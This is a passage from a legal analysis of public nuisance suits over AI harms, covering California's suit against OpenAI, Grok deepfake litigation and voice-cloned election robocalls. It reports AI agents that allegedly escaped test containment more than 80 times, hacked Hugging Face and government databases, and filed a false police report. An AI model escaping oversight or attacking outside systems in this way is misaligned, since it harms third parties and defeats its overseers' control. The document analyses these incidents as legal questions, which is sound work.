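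Bonta seeks abatement under section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which allows authorized public officers to abate a public nuisance. The code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health, or that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property by obstructing the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Bonta has also sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices and allows civil penalties.

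OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state, however, accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

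The point about other labs will probably work no better as a defense to liability than it did for Meta, and it could even help California show that the danger was well known. It may matter more when a judge chooses a remedy, as it did in New Mexico.

### The lead paint test

*People v. ConAgra* (2017), which Biedscheid drew on in New Mexico, is California's leading authority on when a company is responsible for a public nuisance of this modern kind. Ten cities and counties sued paint manufacturers over lead paint in homes, which poisons children as it wears into dust and flakes. Most of the paint had been on the walls for more than half a century, so the companies no longer controlled it. The California Court of Appeal held that liability depended on whether the companies had helped create the hazard, not on whether they still controlled the paint.

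To be liable, a company had to know of the hazard and affirmatively promote the use that created it. Selling a dangerous product or failing to warn about it was not enough. The court upheld findings that NL Industries, Sherwin-Williams and ConAgra's predecessor had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it could harm children.

The promotion requirement narrowed the case. The court found too little evidence that the companies had promoted interior lead paint after 1950, so it excluded homes built from 1951 onward. The abatement fund fell from the trial judge's $1.15 billion to $409 million, and the three companies settled for $305 million in 2019, after nineteen years of litigation.

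A Florida court does not have to follow *ConAgra*, but the test shows where Uthmeier's facts are strong. Florida alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default," advertised it for managing health, and released one model without enough safety review despite warnings from its own scientists. If ordinary, prolonged conversation makes teenagers dependent, OpenAI promoted the use that causes the harm, as the paint makers did. The comparison fails for violence because nobody alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a way to plan a shooting. Failing to prevent that use is closer to the conduct that the California court found insufficient.

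California's suit depends less on the promotion requirement, which distinguishes a manufacturer that helped create a hazard in someone else's house from one that merely sold the material. OpenAI ran the tests itself, so its conduct is directly connected to the hazard. To establish knowledge, the state points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings show that the company understood the general danger, but the state will have to rely on the earlier signs of escape to show that OpenAI knew its own test environment was unsafe.

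| Element | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Mostly ChatGPT users, and victims of some users' violence | Outsiders whose computers the agents reached |
| Public right | Public health, safety and peace | Safe use of connected computer systems |
| Control | OpenAI operates ChatGPT, but users direct the conversations | OpenAI designed and ran the tests |
| Knowledge | Warnings from its own scientists | Its warnings about cyberattacks, and signs of earlier escapes |
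| Causation | Users' choices, other people's crimes and other causes of mental illness intervene | No outside person directed the agents |
| Continuing condition | ChatGPT remains in use | Depends on whether current tests are still unsafe |
| Abatement | Safer design, warnings and possibly treatment | Safer testing and possibly repairs to affected systems |

California's case resembles the older nuisances in most of these respects. A factory owner cannot use a product's warning label as a defense against neighbors harmed by the factory's fumes, and people whose systems an escaped agent attacks have likewise never agreed to any terms of service. The Section 230 defense that Meta raised is also weak here, because the state objects to attacks by OpenAI's agents, not to anything a user posted.

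But California's claim of a public right is weaker than it appears in the table. Hugging Face is one company, and an attack on its computers is a private injury. The harm to foreign government databases fell on people outside California. To show a public nuisance, Bonta has to connect these incidents to a considerable number of Californians, probably by arguing that everyone who depends on networked computers faces the same danger.

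*ConAgra* offers him some support. The homes in that case were private too, but the court still found a public right at stake because the community depends on housing, as it does on water or electricity. Computer networks are at least as widely shared as housing. But the lead was already in many homes, whereas most Californians face only the possibility of a future attack.

### Whether a future escape can be a nuisance

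The Hugging Face attack is over, so if OpenAI has since secured its test environment, it could argue that there is nothing left to abate and that the remedy for a past accident is damages. The state has to identify a condition that still exists. Its best candidate is the practice of testing highly capable models without adequate containment or monitoring, because each test creates a new risk.

Officials can sue over a nuisance before it causes harm. Explosives stored in the middle of a city, for example, are a nuisance before they explode. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a toxic chemical landfill and remove the waste. The feared contamination had not yet occurred, but the evidence showed that it was highly probable. One justice would have required a lower probability when the threatened harm is more severe.

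That sliding scale would help California, which fears that escaped agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and banks. But the probability of such harm is hard to estimate. Experts could examine the soil under the landfill, and they know how explosives behave. OpenAI's next model does not exist yet, and it may behave differently from the models that escaped in July. More than 80 losses of control are good evidence of a recurring problem, but a judge would also want to know how many tests the company ran, how serious each incident was, and what it changed afterward. OpenAI holds most of that information, and the lawsuit may be useful to the state simply because a court can compel the company to hand it over.

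### What abatement would consist of

In the lead paint case, abatement meant finding hazardous paint in identifiable homes and making it safe, a task that would eventually end. An order against unsafe testing would be more like a permanent set of operating rules. It might require OpenAI to isolate experimental models from the internet, have people watch the tests, stop them at the first sign of an escape, and promptly tell the authorities and anyone affected.

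A judge could base some of these rules on promises OpenAI has already made. The state alleges that the company told the public it used secure test environments and robust monitoring, then failed to follow its own policies. Holding a company to its stated safeguards requires less technical judgment than inventing new ones. But those safeguards might be inadequate even if OpenAI follows them, and they will quickly become outdated as models improve. A judge who tries to keep them current will need outside experts and will have to supervise OpenAI for years. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was already before Congress when California sued, which gives OpenAI another reason to argue that the court should leave such rules to legislators.

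The California Department of Justice argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Making OpenAI pay to repair systems that its agents damaged would fit the idea of abatement, but better cybersecurity across the state would be harder to justify as an abatement expense. Those defenses would also stop human criminals, and hospitals and banks needed them before the agents escaped. A judge would have to separate the extra cost of guarding against OpenAI's agents from the cost of ordinary security, with even less evidence than Biedscheid had when he estimated Meta's share of New Mexico's mental health costs.

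### Other laws that might fit better

The obvious alternative to nuisance is a negligence claim. If OpenAI carelessly let its agents escape, Hugging Face can sue for its losses from the attack. But the two companies could settle for a payment that leaves OpenAI's testing unchanged, and people who have not yet suffered a loss would usually have no negligence claim. Nuisance law lets the state act on their behalf before another incident.

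Computer-crime law covers the attack itself but may not reach OpenAI. California and federal hacking statutes generally punish people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. California's theory is that OpenAI ran dangerous tests without proper oversight, not that anyone there decided to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would therefore have to attribute the agents' purposes to the company, which a nuisance case based on careless conduct does not require.

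The closest alternative to nuisance is the other claim in Bonta's suit, under the Unfair Competition Law. That law already allows a court to issue an injunction and impose civil penalties without proof that anyone interfered with a public right. If California mainly wants safer testing, the nuisance claim adds little except a second route to the same order. It matters much more if the state wants OpenAI to pay for repairs beyond its own systems.

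Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, filed a broader suit over similar incidents under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. They allege, among other things, that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Suing five companies avoids the objection that OpenAI has been singled out. The groups also avoid public nuisance law's special injury requirement by suing under the Unfair Competition Law.

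Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over safety, particularly that of young users, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear whether any of them pleaded public nuisance, so their suits cannot yet count as support for Florida's theory.

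## Sexual deepfakes and disinformation

Public officials can sue over a public nuisance that has not harmed them personally, but private people normally need a special injury. In January 2026 two women brought public nuisance claims against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its chatbot, Grok, had turned photographs of them into sexual deepfakes. Their injuries are easy to see, but it is harder to say which public right xAI violated. The public right is easier to identify for political disinformation, because everyone has a stake in elections, but the First Amendment protects much false political speech.

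### The Grok images and the two lawsuits

From December 24, 2025, any user of X, Musk's social media platform, could tag Grok's account under a photograph and ask for changes, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Users soon began asking it to undress women. According to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and the New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

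These estimates include consensual images. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* cites a suggestion by the AI-detection company Copyleaks that the trend began with adult performers using Grok on their own pictures. There are therefore fewer victims than images, though the complaint alleges thousands of victims.

The law firm Berger Montague filed that complaint in a California federal court on January 23 for a South Carolina woman, Jane Doe, and everyone in the United States whom Grok had depicted in the same way. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) lists eleven claims, including public nuisance. The plaintiffs amended the complaint in the spring, and it is unclear whether they kept the nuisance claim. xAI tried to have the case paused or moved to Texas, which X's terms of service specify as the place for users to sue. A judge refused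 both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued in New York on January 15. She alleges that Grok showed her as a child in a string bikini and as an adult in sexually explicit poses, and that it made many more such images after promising to stop. She brought claims for nuisance, defective design and negligence. xAI moved her case to federal court and sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service. The New York judge denied her a temporary restraining order, and by July had ordered her case transferred to Texas and refused to delay the transfer, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026) reports. Her petition to a federal appeals court was still pending then. No ruling on either woman's nuisance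 claim has been reported as of early December 2026.

Control should be the easiest element for both women to prove. On January 8 xAI limited Grok's image editing on X to paying subscribers, and a week later it announced that in some places Grok would stop making sexualized edits of real people. Doe alleges that the second change worked in the United Kingdom but had no effect in the United States. If she is right, xAI had a working remedy and chose where to apply it. She also lists safeguards that other companies use, such as filters that reject certain requests and classifiers that check an image before anyone sees it. A judge could order xAI to adopt them, but an order could not recall copies people have already saved.

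### The special injury rule

The rule goes back to a 1535 English case in which a judge gave the example of a ditch dug across a highway. Everyone who has to go around the ditch suffers the same inconvenience, and leaving that wrong to the authorities spares the courts thousands of identical suits. But a rider who falls in at night suffers a different kind of harm and can sue.

Private plaintiffs cannot sue for public nuisance just because they suffered more of the same harm as the public. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when construction accidents closed parts of Manhattan. Some had lost more than others, but the whole neighborhood had suffered the same kind of loss. California's Civil Code similarly allows a private suit only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to the person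 suing.

Jane Doe appears to meet this test. She posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on January 2, and found the next day that Grok had put her in a revealing bikini. More than 100 people saw the image in the three days X took to remove it, and she lost about five hours of unpaid work dealing with it. Other X users may have disliked seeing such pictures or worried about their own, but they did not have to explain to anyone that a picture of them was fake.

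Three more plaintiffs have since joined her, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Grok allegedly posted at least six altered images of a plaintiff from Ohio, and two of a New Jersey man who had posted a shirtless photograph. Both have the same kind of special injury as Doe. xAI might object that thousands of other victims suffered the same injury. But the rule compares a plaintiff with the general public, not with other victims, so if a hundred riders fell into the ditch, each would have a claim.

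The fourth plaintiff, also from South Carolina, alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. Her injury may be the worst of the four, but it is the hardest to fit into a nuisance claim because he did not share the images on X. A special injury must come from the same interference that affects the public. If the public right is to use a shared platform safely, her injury happened outside that platform, and she would need to assert a broader right, such as freedom from the risk that anyone's photograph could be altered in this way.

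St. Clair also meets the test through the images themselves. She further alleges that X retaliated by cutting off her income from her account. The public did not share that financial loss, but it adds little to the nuisance claim because it came from a decision about her account, not from the spread of deepfakes.

The more personal these injuries are, however, the more they look like violations of private rights. Doe's complaint derives a public right to be free of such deepfakes from the rights to peace, privacy, comfort, and health and safety. Privacy is a poor basis for a public right because it is among the most individual of rights. The better argument is that Grok made it dangerous for anyone to post a photograph in a place that millions of people use, just as the ditch made the highway dangerous for every rider. A court that followed the Oklahoma court's reasoning would probably still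 see many private wrongs. The argument is strongest for the pictures that Grok itself posted publicly, because xAI put the danger in the shared space.

### Section 230 and images that the company's model makes

Section 230 covers only content supplied by others. St. Clair argues that it cannot protect xAI because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation," according to her complaint, as quoted by The Verge.

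The text of the statute favors her because it treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing content as a provider of it. An X user supplies a lawful photograph and an instruction, and Grok supplies the unlawful part, the realistic body. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The user may share the blame for the picture without being its only creator.

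xAI's best reply is that Grok is a tool like a photo editor, and that the user decides what to do with it. Baldocchi writes that courts usually confine deepfake claims to the individual offenders because Section 230 protects platforms that offer generative AI. That describes services that host other people's deepfakes better than a company whose model draws them and whose account publishes them. The distinction would still limit any remedy. If users save Grok's pictures and post them again, Section 230 probably protects X for hosting those copies, even though xAI's model made the originals.

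### Why Baltimore's suit is different

On March 24, 2026, Baltimore sued xAI, X and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, under the city's Consumer Protection Ordinance. It did not sue for public nuisance, although it could have done so without showing a special injury. The city alleges that the companies told the public they prohibited nonconsensual sexual content and sexualized images of minors while Grok was producing both. It seeks civil penalties for each violation, an injunction, restitution and the surrender of profits.

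The choice lets the city avoid the argument over public rights. It also gives the city a better answer to a Section 230 defense, because the claim concerns the companies' own promises. The city also answers that defense by arguing that Grok is the "creator" of the images.

But suing under the ordinance has disadvantages for the city. The ordinance protects consumers, and many of the people in the images may never have used X or Grok. A claim based on broken promises is also weaker if the company stops making them or can show that everyone knew what it was selling. xAI openly advertised a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity, which makes its conduct look worse but also makes it harder to argue that its customers were deceived. The city refers in its complaint to abating harm to public health and safety, but it does not ask for an abatement fund, which could have paid for counseling or help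 removing images.

After Baltimore sued, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November over Grok's sexualized images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). It is unclear whether either pleaded public nuisance.

### Proposals to treat disinformation as pollution

Many writers describe disinformation as pollution, but few legal scholars have turned the comparison into a public nuisance claim. Law professor Jack Balkin develops a related idea in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017). He argues that companies should have a duty not to become "algorithmic nuisances" by using computing power to push the costs of their decisions onto the public. He is mainly concerned with algorithms that judge people, such as applicants for jobs or credit. He defends the public's interest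 in not bearing those costs, which is different from a right to accurate information.

Omri Ben-Shahar, in *Data Pollution* (2019), argues that the misuse of personal data damages individual privacy and also public goods such as elections. This argument comes closer to recognizing a public right to a healthy information environment. But he offers little support for a nuisance suit, because he thinks tort law is as poorly suited to data pollution as it was to industrial pollution and prefers tools modeled on environmental regulation.

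A general right to true public information would require judges to decide what is true in politics. A right to take part in an election without being deceived about how to vote is much narrower, and a court can usually check the disputed statement against the election rules.

### The New Hampshire robocalls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice. The recording urged Democrats to save their votes for November, which was misleading because voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

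Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls and said he wanted to warn people about AI. He paid a magician, Paul Carpenter, to make the recording, and Carpenter said he used software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, after his lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not sanctioned it. The League of Women Voters and several voters sued under voting rights, telephone and state election laws, not public nuisance law.

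A nuisance suit would have a good argument that the calls interfered with a public right. Although people vote individually, everyone in the state shares the result, so a lie that keeps some voters home affects the others too. The interference was arguably unreasonable because federal law forbids callers to disguise their number to defraud or cause harm. The acquittal would not decide the matter, since a civil plaintiff has a lighter burden of proof. It is less certain that the interference was significant, since Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate and nobody knows how many people the calls kept home.

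The three possible defendants differ mainly in what they knew and controlled.

| Element | Kramer, the caller | Lingo, the carrier | ElevenLabs, the toolmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew the voice was fake | Could have checked whether the caller had a right to the number | Knew in general that cloned voices can deceive |
| Control | Chose the message, the voice and the timing | Could block calls on its own network | Could restrict the software, but not stop the calls |
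| Causation | Direct | Foreseeable, if its checks were weak | Carpenter's and Kramer's choices intervene |
| Possible order | No more deceptive calls | Proper checks on callers | No cloning of a voice without consent |

Kramer is the obvious defendant. Lingo resembles the opioid distributors in *Huntington*, because phone carriers have a regulatory duty to check their traffic. Lingo had given the calls the highest level of attestation, which certifies that the caller has the right to use the number shown. ElevenLabs is further removed from the harm. Under California's lead paint test, it would be liable only if it had promoted the harmful use, and offering a voice-cloning tool to the public does not amount to promoting it for impersonating presidents.

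Abatement is the weakest element against all three. The calls ended within a day and the primary was over two days later, so a court could only try to prevent the next incident. A private plaintiff could ask for damages instead, as the bystander injured by fireworks did in the old New York case. Voters who stayed home because of the call would have a special injury, as would Sullivan if angry voters called her number, but voters who only felt less confident in the primary would not.

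### The First Amendment objection

The Supreme Court has refused to exclude false statements as a category from First Amendment protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honors. The First Amendment also limits tort law. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court set aside damages against people who picketed near a soldier's funeral, partly because jurors asked to decide what is "outrageous" may punish opinions they dislike. The public nuisance standard of "unreasonable interference" gives jurors about as much freedom. Satirists and campaigners who cannot tell in advance what a court will find unreasonable may stay silent about things they have a right to say.

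California's experience shows that even a detailed statute has little legal room to restrict election deepfakes. The state passed two such laws in 2024, and Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged them in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. He held that Section 230 barred A.B. 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, and did not decide the free speech question. He found that A.B. 2839, which applied to people who distributed such content, violated the First Amendment.

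A broad nuisance claim could fail for both reasons. An order requiring platforms to take down users' deepfakes would resemble the first law, and an order against their creators would resemble the second. A nuisance claim would also be vaguer than either law, because California's legislators at least tried to define the content they prohibited.

Supporters of liability can answer that some lies have never had full protection. *Alvarez* left laws against fraud intact. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That power covers the most harmful part of the New Hampshire recording, the suggestion that a vote in January would be wasted. The recording's claim that voting in the primary would help Republicans is ordinary political argument and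 falls outside that power, as does most of what people call disinformation.

Another answer is to regulate design and conduct instead of messages. A carrier can verify who is calling without listening to the call, and a voice-cloning company can ask for the speaker's consent regardless of what the script says. These duties are easier to defend, though a rule covering only candidates' voices would again depend on content.

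### Liability for the makers of deepfake tools

Product liability is the main alternative to nuisance for people harmed by deepfakes, and both Doe and St. Clair have pleaded the two together. Under New York's test, as Baldocchi explains it, St. Clair must show that xAI marketed a product whose design was not reasonably safe, and that the design was a substantial factor in her injury. The jury weighs the product's usefulness against its risks. That should help her, because xAI could block requests to undress strangers while keeping an image editor's ordinary uses. Unlike in nuisance, she does not have to show a public right or a special injury, but she must persuade a court that Grok is a product.

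The difference matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the plaintiffs' law firm Lieff Cabraser, an amended class action describes these models as the basis of other companies' "nudify" apps and names the developer Stability AI as a defendant alongside xAI. It alleges that Stability AI trained its models on child sexual abuse material and released them without adequate safeguards. A developer has no more control over a downloaded model than Johnson & Johnson had over its pills. That could defeat a nuisance claim in a state that requires control, but not a design defect claim, which depends on the product's condition when it left the maker's hands.

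Product liability is poorly suited to disinformation. A voter deceived by a fake call has usually suffered no physical injury or property damage, and the harm to the election is not specific to any individual plaintiff. Public nuisance law at least allows an attorney general to sue on the public's behalf.

A legislature can also impose duties on toolmakers directly. Minnesota banned AI nudification technology in May 2026, with only one lawmaker voting against the ban. The law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued to block it days before it took effect on August 1. The ban meets Merrill's demand that elected bodies decide what counts as a public wrong, and it specifies what companies may not build far more clearly than nuisance law does.

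xAI has challenged Minnesota's AI nudification ban on free speech grounds, arguing that it restricts speech because of its content and is too broad. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though unsympathetic to Musk and to nudification apps, agrees that legislators did not draft the law narrowly enough. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the constitutional question is still open. xAI has appealed.
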